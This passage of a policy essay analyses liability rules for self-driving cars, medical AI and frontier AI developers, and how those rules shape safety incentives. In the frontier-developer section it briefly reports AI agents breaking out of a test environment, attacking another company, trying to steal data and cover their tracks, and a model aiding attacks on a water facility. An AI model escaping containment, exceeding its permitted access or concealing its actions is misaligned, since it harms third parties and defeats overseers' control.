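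In *Automated Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility for Accidents*, Abraham and Rabin (2019) propose a more ambitious plan, Manufacturer Enterprise Responsibility, that would replace lawsuits altogether. Manufacturers would finance a federal fund that paid for any bodily injury arising from the operation of a highly automated vehicle, up to set limits. According to Stanford Lawyer's *Stanford Law Professor Robert Rabin*, riders, pedestrians and cyclists could recover only from this fund. It would not cover injuries caused by an owner's negligence, such as failing to install a software update.

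Rabin compares the plan to workers' compensation, which replaced most lawsuits over workplace injuries a century ago. He expects the search for a "reasonable alternative design" to become unhelpful as driving software relies more on machine learning and keeps changing. He says judges and juries are poorly equipped to assess such software.

The fund would start only when highly automated vehicles made up about 25 per cent of registered vehicles, although Rabin says the figure is "not set in stone". That is roughly 70 million vehicles, whereas Waymo had fewer than 4,500 in November 2026. The plan therefore could not help a company that is staying out of the market today because it fears lawsuits.

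### Charging every new car

In an essay for the Cato Institute, law professor Kyle Logue proposes that carmakers pay for every crash involving the new cars they sell, whether a person or a computer is driving. An injured person would have to prove only that the harm arose from the use of the car. This system, called enterprise liability, would replace both lawsuits against drivers and product liability suits against carmakers. It would probably cover only economic losses, meaning medical bills, lost income and damaged property.

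Logue favors making carmakers pay for crashes because he thinks courts and drivers are bad at weighing the costs and benefits of precautions, while insurers are good at it but cover only a fraction of the harm. Carmakers would then include the expected cost of crashes in the price of each car. The charge would be smaller for a safer car, which would give buyers a reason to choose a self-driving one.

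A carmaker that has to pay for crashes still can't stop its customers from driving drunk. Logue expects carmakers to pass much of the risk to motor insurers, which can already track speeding and hard braking and set premiums accordingly. Carmakers might also lease cars instead of selling them, so they could take a car back from someone who had lost their insurance. Without such measures, drivers could take less care, as pilots of small aircraft apparently did while the planes' makers were liable.

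Logue also leaves open how long a carmaker should remain responsible for a car and what to do about cars already on the road. If older cars were exempt, they would become cheaper relative to new ones, and some people would keep them longer.

### Paying the state instead of the victim

In *On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles*, Shavell (2019) considers a future in which every car drives itself. Two cars collide, and the people in each lose $25,000. The crash would not have happened if either car had stayed at home, so each trip should carry the full $50,000 cost. The table shows what each traveller bears when manufacturers are liable and add their expected payments to the price of a trip.

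| Rule | Own loss | Compensation received | Charge for the other side's loss | Total borne |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | $25,000 | $0 | $0 | $25,000 |
| Strict liability to the victim | $25,000 | $25,000 | $25,000 | $25,000 |
| Strict liability to the state | $25,000 | $0 | $25,000 | $50,000 |

Ordinary strict liability changes nothing in this model because the two sides' payments to each other cancel out, so travellers still demand too little safety from carmakers and travel too far. If the damages go to the state instead, each side bears the full cost. Under a negligence rule, carmakers would build properly safe cars, but each traveller would bear only $25,000 and still travel too far.

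The further a car travels, the more danger it adds for others. In the model, the number of times two cars come close enough to collide is proportional to the distance each of them travels. If one owner drives 10 per cent further, the other has 10 per cent more of these encounters, even without driving any further.

An injured person would receive none of the damages and would have to rely on their own insurance. That may be acceptable for two travellers who can both buy cover, but the model leaves out pedestrians, who may have no insurance. The state would also need a way to learn about crashes, since victims would gain nothing by reporting them and makers would save money when crashes went unreported.

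The rule would put self-driving cars at an unfair disadvantage if it took effect while people were still driving. Suppose a self-driving car and an ordinary car collide, neither side is careless, and each loses $25,000. If only the self-driving car's maker had to pay the state, its rider would bear $50,000, including the maker's payment passed on to them, and the human driver would bear $25,000. Self-driving cars would then cost their users less only if they were in fewer than half as many of these crashes.

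### Britain's insurer-first rule

British law makes the car's insurer pay first. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer must compensate the people who are hurt, including the policyholder. They don't have to prove a defect. The insurer can then recover the money from anyone legally responsible, such as the carmaker or another driver.

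If a software fault causes a car to hit a cyclist and the harm comes to £200,000, the car's insurer pays the cyclist that sum and then claims it from the carmaker. If the insurer can prove a defect, the carmaker bears the loss and passes it on in the price of its cars. Otherwise, the insurer bears the loss and passes it on in premiums. The cyclist is paid in either case, and an insurer with many similar claims can afford software experts that one cyclist could not.

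The insurer can reduce a payment if the victim was partly to blame. Its policy can also exclude cover for owners' own injuries if they tampered with the software or ignored an update they should have known was critical to safety.

Human drivers in Britain are still liable only for negligence, but the law requires them to carry unlimited cover for injuries to other people. The Motor Insurers' Bureau, which insurers finance, pays the victims of uninsured and hit-and-run drivers. British drivers therefore pay for much more of the harm they cause than American drivers do. As a result, a rule that charges self-driving cars for all their crashes puts those cars at less of a disadvantage in Britain than it would in the United States.

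The rule applies only to vehicles that the government has approved as self-driving. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 created an approval system that requires these vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". In June 2025, the government planned to allow small pilots of driverless taxis and buses from spring 2026 and to bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027. On that timetable, the insurer-first rule would have had little use by the end of 2026.

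| Scheme | Who pays | Which crashes | What victims receive | Can victims sue the maker? | Do human-driven cars face the same charge? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pearl | Buyers and makers, through a tax | Injuries from fully self-driving cars | Economic losses, with pain and suffering undecided | Yes, if they reject the award | No |
| Abraham and Rabin | Makers | Injuries from highly automated vehicles | Compensation for injuries, up to limits | No | No |
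| Logue | Makers | All crashes of new cars | Probably economic losses only | Yes, without proving a defect | Yes, if sold after the law takes effect |
| Shavell | Makers or owners | Crashes between self-driving cars | Nothing from the damages | No, the state collects | The model has none |
| Britain | The car's insurer, then whoever was at fault | Crashes a car causes while driving itself | Ordinary court damages | Yes | No, but drivers need unlimited injury cover |

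### Lowering the charge or equalising it

A scheme can remove the bias against machines either by lowering the share of crash costs that manufacturers pay to the small share that drivers pay, or by raising the drivers' share to match the manufacturers'. Once the shares are equal, liability favours the human driver only when the machine is more dangerous.

By the earlier estimate, American drivers bear roughly $33 of every $100 of harm they cause. The next table compares this with what users of autonomous vehicles would bear under four kinds of scheme. The figures are based on three assumptions: manufacturers pass on the whole charge in their prices, a quarter of the harm is economic, and a quarter of all harm falls on the person who chose the trip. If manufacturers pay only for economic losses, users bear $25 through vehicle prices plus a quarter of the remaining $75, or about $44 in total.

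| Scheme | Cost to a human driver | Cost to users of a machine 15% safer | Cost to users of a machine 82% safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-driving cars only, economic losses | $33 | $37 | $8 |
| Self-driving cars only, all harm | $33 | $85 | $18 |
| All cars, economic losses | $44 | $37 | $8 |
| All cars, all harm | $100 | $85 | $18 |

If only self-driving cars were charged for all the harm they cause, using a machine 15 per cent safer than a human driver would cost $52 more than driving. That penalty may be larger than under current law, where the machine's users would bear about $56 in total if makers paid the 54 per cent that Smith assumes. If all cars were charged alike, the same machine would be $15 cheaper than driving. A machine that is 82 per cent safer is cheaper than driving under all four rules.

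Abraham and Rabin's plan belongs in one of the first two rows, depending on how generous its limits are. It could therefore slow the replacement of human-driven cars, which would still make up three-quarters of all cars when the plan began. Its fund would also pay riders injured by careless human drivers. Unless the fund could recover that money from the drivers, people who used self-driving cars would be paying for human error too.

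Logue's plan fits the third row only for people choosing between two new cars. Someone who could keep an older, exempt car would still compare $33 with $37. A government could avoid this by requiring owners of older cars to buy much more insurance, a possibility Logue raises. The higher cost of driving would fall hardest on poorer families, which he also considers an open problem.

The bias would also disappear if the law capped makers' payments so that users of both kinds of car bore 33 per cent of the harm. But makers would then have less reason to improve their machines. A fix that cost $20 million and prevented $50 million of harm would save a maker and its customers $50 million if they bore all the harm, but only $16.5 million under the cap, so it would not be worth making.

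Pearl's fund would reduce what makers pay if nearly everyone accepted its awards. People who couldn't prove a defect would be better off accepting, but a badly injured person with good evidence of one could expect more from a jury. Makers might therefore pay the tax and still face the most expensive lawsuits. Vaccine makers avoid this problem because federal law bars suits over a vaccine's design.

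A manufacturer may prefer a larger bill if it is predictable. Suppose lawsuits would cost a company $33 million in nine years out of ten and $500 million in the tenth, for an average of about $80 million a year. To survive the bad year, the company needs about $420 million in reserve, which costs another $34 million a year at an 8 per cent cost of capital. A fund that charged $100 million every year would pay victims more than lawsuits would on average, and would cost the company less than the $114 million it would otherwise bear.

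### How a fund divides the bill

Under a flat tax like Pearl's, as with the vaccine tax, a manufacturer would save nothing by making its products safer. Other ways of calculating contributions would reward safety improvements more. Suppose a company with a fifth of the market makes a safety improvement that cuts the fund's payouts by $100 million a year.

If makers shared the fund's costs by market share, the company's bill would fall by $20 million, and its competitors would save the other $80 million. Contributions based on miles driven would have much the same effect. The company would save the full $100 million only if each maker paid for its own cars' injuries.

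Stanford Lawyer reports that Abraham and Rabin would base each manufacturer's contributions on market share at first, and later on how often its cars caused payouts and how large those payouts were. Law360's *Product Liability is the Wrong Standard for Self-Driving Cars* (2019) suggests each manufacturer's share of crashes as one option. This option would reward a company for having fewer crashes but give it less reason to make them milder.

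Basing a manufacturer's charges on its own safety record is harder when its fleet is small. A company whose cars kill two people in an average year could easily have no deaths one year and four the next, even if the cars drove no differently. A fund could average the record over several years, but a company that made its cars safer would then wait longer for its charges to fall.

Pearl relies on the data-sharing programme to replace the lost incentive, since NHTSA could make safety changes a condition of the fund's protection. This would work only if the agency spotted a problem and knew what change to require. Under the flat tax, a maker that discovered a cheap improvement first would have no financial reason to disclose it.

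### Smaller awards and lost evidence

Most of these schemes would pay seriously injured people less than a successful lawsuit would. If a fund covered only economic losses, it would pay about $1.4 million for a death, an eighth of the federal figure. Logue defends the narrower cover by arguing that people rarely buy insurance for pain and suffering, which suggests they don't want to pay for it. This argument applies better to a car's owner than to a pedestrian, who didn't choose the car.

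A low award also weakens the maker's incentive, because a safety improvement that cost $5 million and saved one life would no longer pay for itself. A legislature could separate what the maker pays from what the family receives, as Shavell's rule does. The maker would pay $11.3 million, the family would receive less, and the government would keep the difference.

The fair comparison for a no-fault scheme is with what victims receive today. Someone hit by a driver with $30,000 of cover may collect no more than that, and someone hit by a robotaxi may be unable to prove a defect. Law360 argues that the cost of a product liability suit could easily exceed the damages in most routine cases, because the victim has to find an expert who can identify the software error. A fund that paid every victim's medical bills and lost wages would leave many of them better off.

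A fund would also spend less on lawyers. Victims receive about $100 of every $200 spent in product liability cases. If the fund's legal costs were as low as the vaccine fund's, they would receive about $177, not counting the government's own costs.

Johnson opposes making a fund the only remedy. That would require federal pre-emption, a federal law that overrides state law and so blocks most injury suits. He thinks the risk that mass lawsuits will ruin large developers is too small to justify pre-emption. He also warns that it would mainly benefit established carmakers and large technology companies.

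He argues that lawsuits do more than transfer money. They can force a company to hand over internal documents, which may alert the public and regulators to a danger they didn't know about. A company that fears having to reveal its software has another reason to avoid crashes. Lawsuits can also give force to voluntary industry safety standards. Some victims care more about hearing a company admit fault in public than about being paid.

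These are good reasons to keep the courts open, but they count less against Pearl's fund, which lets people refuse an award and sue. Johnson also overstates the problem by arguing that an exclusive fund would remove all deterrence. A fund financed by a flat tax would remove nearly all of it, but one that charged each maker for its own vehicles' payouts would keep much of the financial incentive to make them safer.

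The evidence that lawsuits produce is harder to replace. Most lawsuits settle privately, so they reveal less than Johnson suggests, and a regulator with the power to demand data could get it sooner. But a regulator may be short of staff or unwilling to act. Totaro and Raso don't specify which safety data makers would have to provide or how much of it the public would see. A fund that published every claim, with the car's recording of the crash, would give researchers more evidence than a few trials do.

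### American law at the end of 2026

Congress has not created a fund of this kind or passed a national liability rule for self-driving cars. The 2017 and 2021 versions of the main bill on these cars, the SELF DRIVE Act, failed, according to Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles*. A House panel advanced a third version in February 2026 by 12 votes to 11. One of its two sponsors, the Democrat Debbie Dingell, withdrew her support and voted against it, according to Smart Cities Dive (2026).

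The bill would stop states from banning the sale of vehicles whose makers had prepared a safety case, a documented argument that the vehicle is safe. But a company that followed the federal rules could still be liable under ordinary state law, according to a summary by PolicyRisk. The bill would therefore pre-empt state regulation but not injury suits, which Johnson opposes pre-empting.

A larger transport bill, the BUILD America 250 Act, deals with heavy commercial vehicles. Sidley's *The BUILD America 250 Act* explains that the maker of a fully self-driving truck would take on the duties of a human driver while the truck was operating, and would have to show that the truck was at least as safe as one with a human driver. These provisions would not cover most robotaxis, which are too small.

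This makes liability nearly equal for human-driven and autonomous trucks, because haulage companies already pay when their drivers are careless, and a maker with the same duties would pay for the same kinds of mistake. But the bill would keep strict liability where it already applies, so a truck's maker could still owe damages for a crash for which a careful human driver would not be liable.

The House transport committee approved the bill in May with only one member of each party opposed, but it had gone no further by mid-November, according to *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill* (Wilson, 2026). Rick Larsen, the Democrat likely to lead the committee after the midterm elections, said he would not start over. Safety campaigners want him to, partly because they think the bill would let companies put untested vehicles on the road.

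Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* reported in July 2026 that the federal government was also working on rules for how self-driving cars must behave on the road. Such rules could affect lawsuits even without changing liability law, because an injured person could cite a violation as evidence of a defect and a manufacturer could cite compliance in its defence.

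For now, someone injured by a robotaxi normally relies on state negligence and product liability law, though a few states have added their own rules. Since 2016, Michigan has required carmakers that run certain self-driving fleets to accept liability when the driving system is at fault. Virginia moved closer to regulating self-driving vehicles in 2026, amid concerns about safety and liability (Cline, 2026, *Virginia Moves Toward Regulating Self-Driving Vehicles Amid Safety and Liability Concerns*). In August, Chenoweth (2026) reported that other states were writing rules for driverless trucks while facing public opposition and lawsuits (*Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules*).

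## Keeping a human responsible for the machine's work

A company that fears liability can still release its machine by selling it as an assistant, requiring a person to approve what it produces, and leaving that person responsible for the mistakes. Tesla took this approach with Autopilot. It is also the usual arrangement in medicine, where the law reserves most diagnoses and prescriptions for licensed professionals.

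### Who is liable when a doctor uses AI

A doctor is negligent if their care falls below that of a reasonably competent doctor in the same field and harms the patient. In *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Price, Gerke and Cohen applied this rule to AI and concluded that doctors are safest from liability when they give standard care, whatever the system advises. The table shows the legal outcomes under this rule when a patient is harmed.

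| What the doctor does | The doctor's liability | The maker's liability |
|---|---|---|
| Follows wrong advice | Liable if a competent doctor would have noticed the error | Possible, but the doctor's decision makes the claim harder to win |
| Rejects right advice | Liable if rejecting it was unreasonable, and the advice is evidence against the doctor | Unlikely, since the system was right |
| Never consults the system | Usually none, unless competent doctors would have used it | None |

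The last row could change as more doctors use these systems. In a 1932 case about tugboats without radios, Learned Hand held that a whole industry can be negligent if it is too slow to adopt a useful device. Courts have usually been easier on doctors, judging them by what other doctors do. For now, then, a doctor who ignores a safer machine, like a driver who keeps driving, is unlikely to be held liable for that choice.

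Hospitals generally pay for the negligence of the doctors they employ. Brian Anderson, who runs the Coalition for Health AI, said that in most states the provider remains liable when an AI tool is involved. *The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (Tanner, 2026) also quotes him describing a "standoff" between hospitals and the leading AI companies over who will be responsible for systems that act more independently.

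A contract can help to protect a machine's maker from liability. After Joshua Sampson died, his family sued two doctors, a clinic and HeartWise, whose software screened patients for heart abnormalities. In the Supreme Court of Alabama's *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation* (2023), the family lost its negligence claim against HeartWise. Bettelheim's *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (2026) attributes the loss to a licensing agreement that left final medical decisions to doctors, although Justia's *Alabama Supreme Court Opinion Summaries* mentions several reasons. The court dealt separately with the family's claim that HeartWise had misrepresented its programme.

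### What mock jurors decide

Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues asked more than 1,300 people to judge two invented malpractice cases. In one, a radiologist missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. In the other, a radiologist missed a lung cancer and the patient died. The university's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that the researchers randomly assigned participants to five versions, one of which left out AI.

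*Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that when the AI had correctly flagged the problem and the radiologist had rejected its finding, 72.9 per cent of participants sided with the patient in the brain case and 78.7 per cent in the cancer case. Fewer did so when the AI had also missed the problem, or when they knew how often the AI was wrong. The error rate matters because a radiologist who receives 20 false alarms for every true one has good reason to reject most of them.

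In a second experiment, the same group gave 282 people the brain case and varied how the radiologist worked. Penn State Health News' *How AI integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026) reports that nearly 75 per cent found the radiologist had failed in their duty when the radiologist read the scan once, after the AI had flagged it. The share fell to 53 per cent when the radiologist read it once before seeing the AI's result and again afterwards. The radiologist missed the bleed in both versions, so the extra reading made people less likely to fault the doctor but did not help this patient.

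Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer's *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021) studied how AI treatment advice affects doctors' liability, using an experiment with 2,000 American adults. Doctors lowered their risk of liability by accepting advice to give standard care, but they gained no similar protection by rejecting advice to give unusual care.

All these participants read short summaries. They heard no expert witnesses and did not discuss the case as a jury, and most real malpractice claims settle. But doctors and their insurers still have to guess what a jury would do, and the experiments suggest that disagreeing with the AI is risky. Grayson Baird, one of Bernstein's co-authors, said that if a doctor disagrees with the AI and is wrong, "this will be used against you".

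That can lead to unnecessary tests. Suppose an AI flags a scan, and the radiologist correctly believes there is only a one in 1,000 chance of a bleed. Missing one would cause $500,000 of harm, so the expected harm is $500. A follow-up scan costs $1,000, so it isn't worth doing. But the patient and the health insurer pay for the scan, while the radiologist would face the lawsuit over a missed bleed, so the radiologist has a reason to order it anyway.

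The problem may be worse when the AI finds nothing. A radiologist who wrongly agrees with it is less likely to lose a lawsuit than one who rejected a correct alarm. Liability therefore pushes the doctor to agree with the AI whether or not it flags a problem, and the hospital pays for a second opinion that is less independent than it looks.

### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named a more extreme version of this problem in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a person who had little control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails, which protects the system and the company behind it.

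One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447. In 2009, ice blocked the plane's speed sensors over the Atlantic and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots, who had little practice flying by hand at high altitude, lost control, and all 228 people on board died. Elish argues that public accounts focused on the pilots' mistakes and gave too little weight to the automation that had left them unprepared.

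The crash that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe partly fits this description. Zarra's *The cost of AI-driven accidents* reports that Uber's test car detected her about six seconds before the impact but misidentified her. Uber had disabled automatic emergency braking and relied on the safety driver, who was watching a show on a phone. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber, then charged the driver with negligent homicide in 2020. But the driver was careless, and Uber paid a settlement to Herzberg's family.

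A radiologist who has the scan on the screen has real control over the diagnosis, but other doctors have much less. The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest American doctors' organisation, gives the example of a system that makes a plausible recommendation from incomplete laboratory results, when the doctor may have no way to check what data it used. Lack of time also reduces a doctor's control. A doctor who has to approve 400 outputs in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each.

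If the doctor can't detect the error, the threat of damages can only make them avoid the system or buy more insurance. The maker could correct the error but has less reason to, because somebody else pays the damages.

People seem inclined to blame the human operator anyway. Johns Hopkins researchers quoted by Bettelheim found that people consistently considered doctors more liable than AI vendors, hospitals or regulators. They wrote that "responsibility unduly shifts to the human operator" because people assume the operator is in control.

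### When the system alone makes fewer mistakes

Adding a doctor to a diagnostic system can increase errors. In an invented example, 1,000 patients have bleeding in the brain. A doctor alone misses 100 of them, and the system alone misses 40. When reviewing the system's results, the doctor catches 10 bleeds it missed but wrongly overrules it on 30 it found. Together they miss 40 − 10 + 30 = 60.

Each missed bleed causes $500,000 of harm. Assume that patients recover 20 per cent of the harm when a doctor makes the final decision, but 80 per cent when the machine decides alone and its maker is liable. The table leaves out false alarms.

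| Who decides | Missed bleeds | Harm | Damages paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor alone | 100 | $50 million | $10 million |
| Doctor reviewing the system | 60 | $30 million | $6 million |
| System alone | 40 | $20 million | $16 million |

The hospital pays these damages through its malpractice insurance or through the price of the system. If these patients were among 10,000 people scanned, and a doctor's reading cost $50 per scan, having doctors review the scans would add $500,000 to the hospital's costs. The system and doctors together would still cost the hospital $9.5 million less than the system alone, although they would miss 20 more bleeds.

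The same condition applies here as for road crashes. The combination does 1.5 times as much harm as the system alone, so ignoring the doctor's time, liability makes the combination cheaper for the hospital whenever the share of harm charged for the machine is more than 1.5 times the share charged for the doctor. If both shares were 80 per cent, the combination would cost $24.5 million and the system alone $16 million, so the hospital would have a reason to let the system work alone.

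The low share for doctors is realistic. Localio and colleagues (1991) examined New York hospital records from 1984 and found that fewer than 2 per cent of patients injured by negligence filed a malpractice claim. Many patients never learn that a mistake caused their injury. The 80 per cent share for the machine is much more doubtful. The maker's electronic records could make errors easier to prove, as they do for robotaxis, but patients would still have to discover the mistake and prove a design defect. If that were as hard as proving negligence, the bias would disappear.

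### When review reduces error

Some trials have produced results like the one in this example. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 doctors to diagnose written cases with GPT-4 or with only their usual resources. The median score was 76 per cent with GPT-4 and 74 per cent without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent on the same cases.

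The doctors had little training in using the model, and a better arrangement can close much of the gap. In *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), Everett and colleagues had 70 clinicians work with a system designed to compare its reasoning with theirs. The clinicians scored 85 per cent when they saw its opinion first and 82 per cent when they gave their own first, compared with 75 per cent for clinicians using ordinary resources. The AI alone scored 90 per cent, though the difference between it and the assisted clinicians could have been due to chance.

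Written cases favour the machine, because somebody has already examined the patient and decided which facts to include. They also leave out the consequences of a mistake. On the other hand, both trials used models much weaker than the best available in late 2026.

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments in medicine and other fields. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI, but adding a person tended to make the results worse when the AI was better. A likely reason is that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust the machine.

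Review therefore helps when the doctor catches more errors than they introduce, which is most likely when they have information the system lacks. Alan Smith, a family doctor who chairs Utah's medical licensing board, gave an example in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). A blood thinner that was safe six months ago can be dangerous for a patient who has since developed a stomach ulcer. A doctor may find out about the ulcer by talking to the patient, but probably won't from the AI's summary alone.

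Spending doctors' time where it is most needed also helps. In a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening with more than 100,000 women, AI sorted the scans by risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read most of the scans, and two read those with the highest risk. This found 29 per cent more cancers than the usual reading by two radiologists without AI, with 44 per cent fewer readings. The trial is strong evidence for AI with supervision, but no group of women had their scans read by AI alone, so the trial didn't measure how much the radiologists added.

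### Shielding the developer or the doctor

In June 2025, Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced a bill that would write the human's responsibility into federal law. The U.S. Senate's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (2025), or RISE Act, would protect AI developers from civil liability for errors when a "learned professional", such as a doctor or lawyer, uses their product to serve a client.

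To qualify, a developer would have to publish a model card and a model specification before release. The card describes the system's training data, tests, intended uses and limitations, and the specification contains the instructions that shape its behaviour. The developer could leave out trade secrets only if they had nothing to do with safety, and would have to explain each omission in writing. It would also have to tell professionals about the product's known limitations and ways of failing.

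The developer would have 30 days to update these documents after releasing a new version or discovering a serious new kind of failure. If it missed the deadline, it would lose protection for later harm that the delay caused. The protection would not cover recklessness, wilful misconduct, fraud or knowing misrepresentation. *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (Office of Senator Cynthia Lummis, 2025) denies that the bill grants blanket immunity and says that professionals must verify the system's output and stand behind their advice.

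Disclosure would help a doctor who can act on it, but it would do less to get faults fixed. Suppose a $2 million change to the system in the example would prevent 12 missed bleeds, or $6 million of harm. A developer that had to pay for the harm would make the change. Under the RISE Act, it could disclose the fault without fixing it. Hospitals might offer to pay for the change, but at a charged share of 20 per cent it would save them only $1.2 million.

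The RISE Act would also widen the gap between assistants and machines that work alone, because it would protect a developer only while a professional was using its product. The bill defines a learned professional as someone who exercises "independent professional judgment" when using such tools. An injured patient could argue that a doctor with 72 seconds per decision was not exercising that judgment, and that the developer should therefore lose its protection. The bill has not become law, and PolicySoup's *S. 2081 (119th) Bill Overview* lists it as still in committee.

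The American Medical Association (AMA) wants to move responsibility the other way. In November 2026, it called for state and federal laws to protect doctors from liability when an AI product injures a patient despite being used as intended. It also wants to require AI companies to carry enough insurance and publish data on how their products perform. In its October framework, the AMA criticises contract terms that make customers cover a vendor's liability, according to Bruce (2026) in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*.

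The AMA represents the doctors who would gain from this protection, but many economists would accept its principle that responsibility should go to whoever is best placed to understand and prevent the harm. That principle supports holding the maker liable for a fault that no doctor could detect. It gives less support to complete immunity for doctors, since a doctor who knows they can't be sued has less reason to look for the errors they could catch.

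### AI that carries its own malpractice insurance

Utah is testing what happens when the company accepts the risk. In January 2026, the state allowed a start-up called Doctronic to renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs through a chatbot. The chatbot checks the patient's existing prescription, asks about their medical history, and either renews the prescription or passes the request to a doctor. It can't prescribe new drugs or controlled substances.

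Utah relaxed its licensing rules for Doctronic without protecting the company from lawsuits. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) preserves all legal remedies for people harmed by the AI and requires Doctronic to cover claims against the state agencies involved. According to Fortune (2026), Doctronic also has a malpractice insurance policy for the AI, which the company says holds the AI to the same legal standards as a doctor.

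If it works out that way, such a policy could remove the bias in the worked example. With a charged share of 20 per cent, the system alone would cost the hospital $4 million in damages, compared with $6.5 million for the combination. But courts haven't yet decided whether a company in Doctronic's position has the same responsibility as a prescribing doctor. Michelle Mello, a professor of health law, says in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* that this is mostly because nobody has asked them to.

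Doctors are supposed to review the first 250 renewals in each category of drug, and a random 10 per cent after that. Sampling is good at catching errors that software repeats many times. If a faulty rule affected 50 renewals, the chance that the sample would miss them all would be 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 per cent. If it affected only five, the chance would be 59 per cent. The reviewer must still recognise an error in the sample, and by then some patients may already have taken the drug.

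The state's medical licensing board, which learned of the pilot only after it had begun, asked in April for it to be suspended. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal. That was still true in July, though Doctronic expected to move to fully automatic renewals soon. In an undated update from the pilot's first months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported that there had been no serious safety incidents but that there was not yet robust evidence of benefits.

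*Utah Sandbox Approves AI Prescription Refills* (Yesil, 2026) reports early data in which reviewing doctors agreed with the system in 91 per cent of cases at first and 97 per cent after a second review. If both figures cover the same cases, about two-thirds of the disagreements were resolved in the system's favour. Zach Boyd, who heads the state's AI office, said the system's errors were mostly uncontroversial requests that it sent to doctors. Yesil points out that agreement with doctors doesn't show that patients avoided harm. Showing that would require following patients over time.

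A model bill from the Cicero Institute, a think tank that favours medical AI, would go further by licensing companies whose AI diagnoses and treats patients without supervision. Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026) explains that a company would start with a two-year provisional licence. It would get a full one once its system performed at least as well as "a reasonably prudent human healthcare provider". If the state took more than 90 days to decide on an application, the company would receive the provisional licence automatically, based on its own sworn statement. Idaho and Iowa considered earlier versions in 2026, but neither passed one.

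## Liability and safety incentives at frontier AI developers

A robotaxi only drives, but a general-purpose AI model can write software, answer medical questions and operate other programs by itself. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable of these models, therefore face claims over very different harms. The argument for relief from liability applies when a model takes over a person's work and makes fewer mistakes than the person would have, but not when it does damage that nobody would have done without it.

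### Errors that replace human errors, and harms that are new

Suppose a bookkeeper makes ten costly mistakes a year, and the model that takes over the books makes three. Those three are replacement errors, because they occur in work that a person would otherwise have done and also made mistakes in. Wrong medical advice and faulty code are usually replacement errors too. Herbosch (2025) points out in *Liability for AI Agents* that AI decisions, like human ones, are bound to be imperfect.

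Now suppose the model needs a figure from a supplier and breaks into the supplier's computers to get it. Even a careless bookkeeper wouldn't do that, so the break-in is an added harm.

AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with little supervision, have already done similar things. 葉 (2026) reports in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* that about 1,200 OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment, attacked the AI company Hugging Face, and tried to steal data and cover their tracks. Large-scale misuse is also an added harm, because the attacker intends the damage and the machine is not replacing a human mistake. At a Senate hearing in September 2026, an executive from the security company Dragos described a model that led an attacker towards the control network of a water facility and attempted more than 2,800 attacks on login credentials.

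The earlier condition for a bias against machines was a_m × M > a_h × H, where H is the harm that people would cause in the same work. When a model adds a harm that people would not have caused, H is zero. Any liability then makes using the model more expensive than not using it, as it should, because using the model adds M to the total harm.

Some attacks would have happened without the model. If that is true of 40 out of 100 attacks, the model added only 60. Developers can also point out that their models help defenders find security flaws, but they can sell that help and still make misuse difficult. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil contrasts AI with guns. Nobody can make a gun that works for home defence but not for murder, whereas AI developers are working on safeguards that would block misuse and leave other uses alone.

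Even for replacement errors, liability puts the model at a disadvantage only if the share of harm charged to its developer is high enough to cancel the model's safety advantage. Software firms are charged for very little of the harm their programmers' errors cause. Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, describes a "liability wall" around the industry. Companies disclaim responsibility in their terms of service, and most tort law concerns physical harm. If software firms and the developers of coding models both pay almost nothing for bugs, the law favours neither programmers nor models.

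Ball wants to keep the liability shield for traditional software but doubts that AI should have it much longer. If courts removed it for AI alone, they could create the bias against safer machines that the original argument describes. Users could then face higher liability costs from a model than from a programmer, even if the model wrote half as many dangerous bugs.

### What liability does to a developer's choices

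Weil wrote *Your AI Breaks It?* while California was considering SB 1047, a 2024 bill on frontier models. He then considered negligence the only clearly available basis for suing an AI developer. Suppose OpenAI ran all the usual tests before releasing a model, and someone later bypassed its safeguards to run a huge internet scam. Weil thought OpenAI would probably not be liable, even if its engineers knew the safeguards were unlikely to hold.

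A liability rule that depends on what a company knew can discourage testing. In an invented example, a test costs $5 million and has a 10 per cent chance of revealing a fault. The fault would cause $200 million of harm, and fixing it would cost $20 million. The table shows the company's expected cost.

| What the company does | Liable only for faults it knew about | Liable for all harm |
|---|---|---|
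| Doesn't test | $0 | $20 million |
| Tests and fixes any fault | $7 million | $7 million |
| Tests and leaves any fault | $25 million | $25 million |

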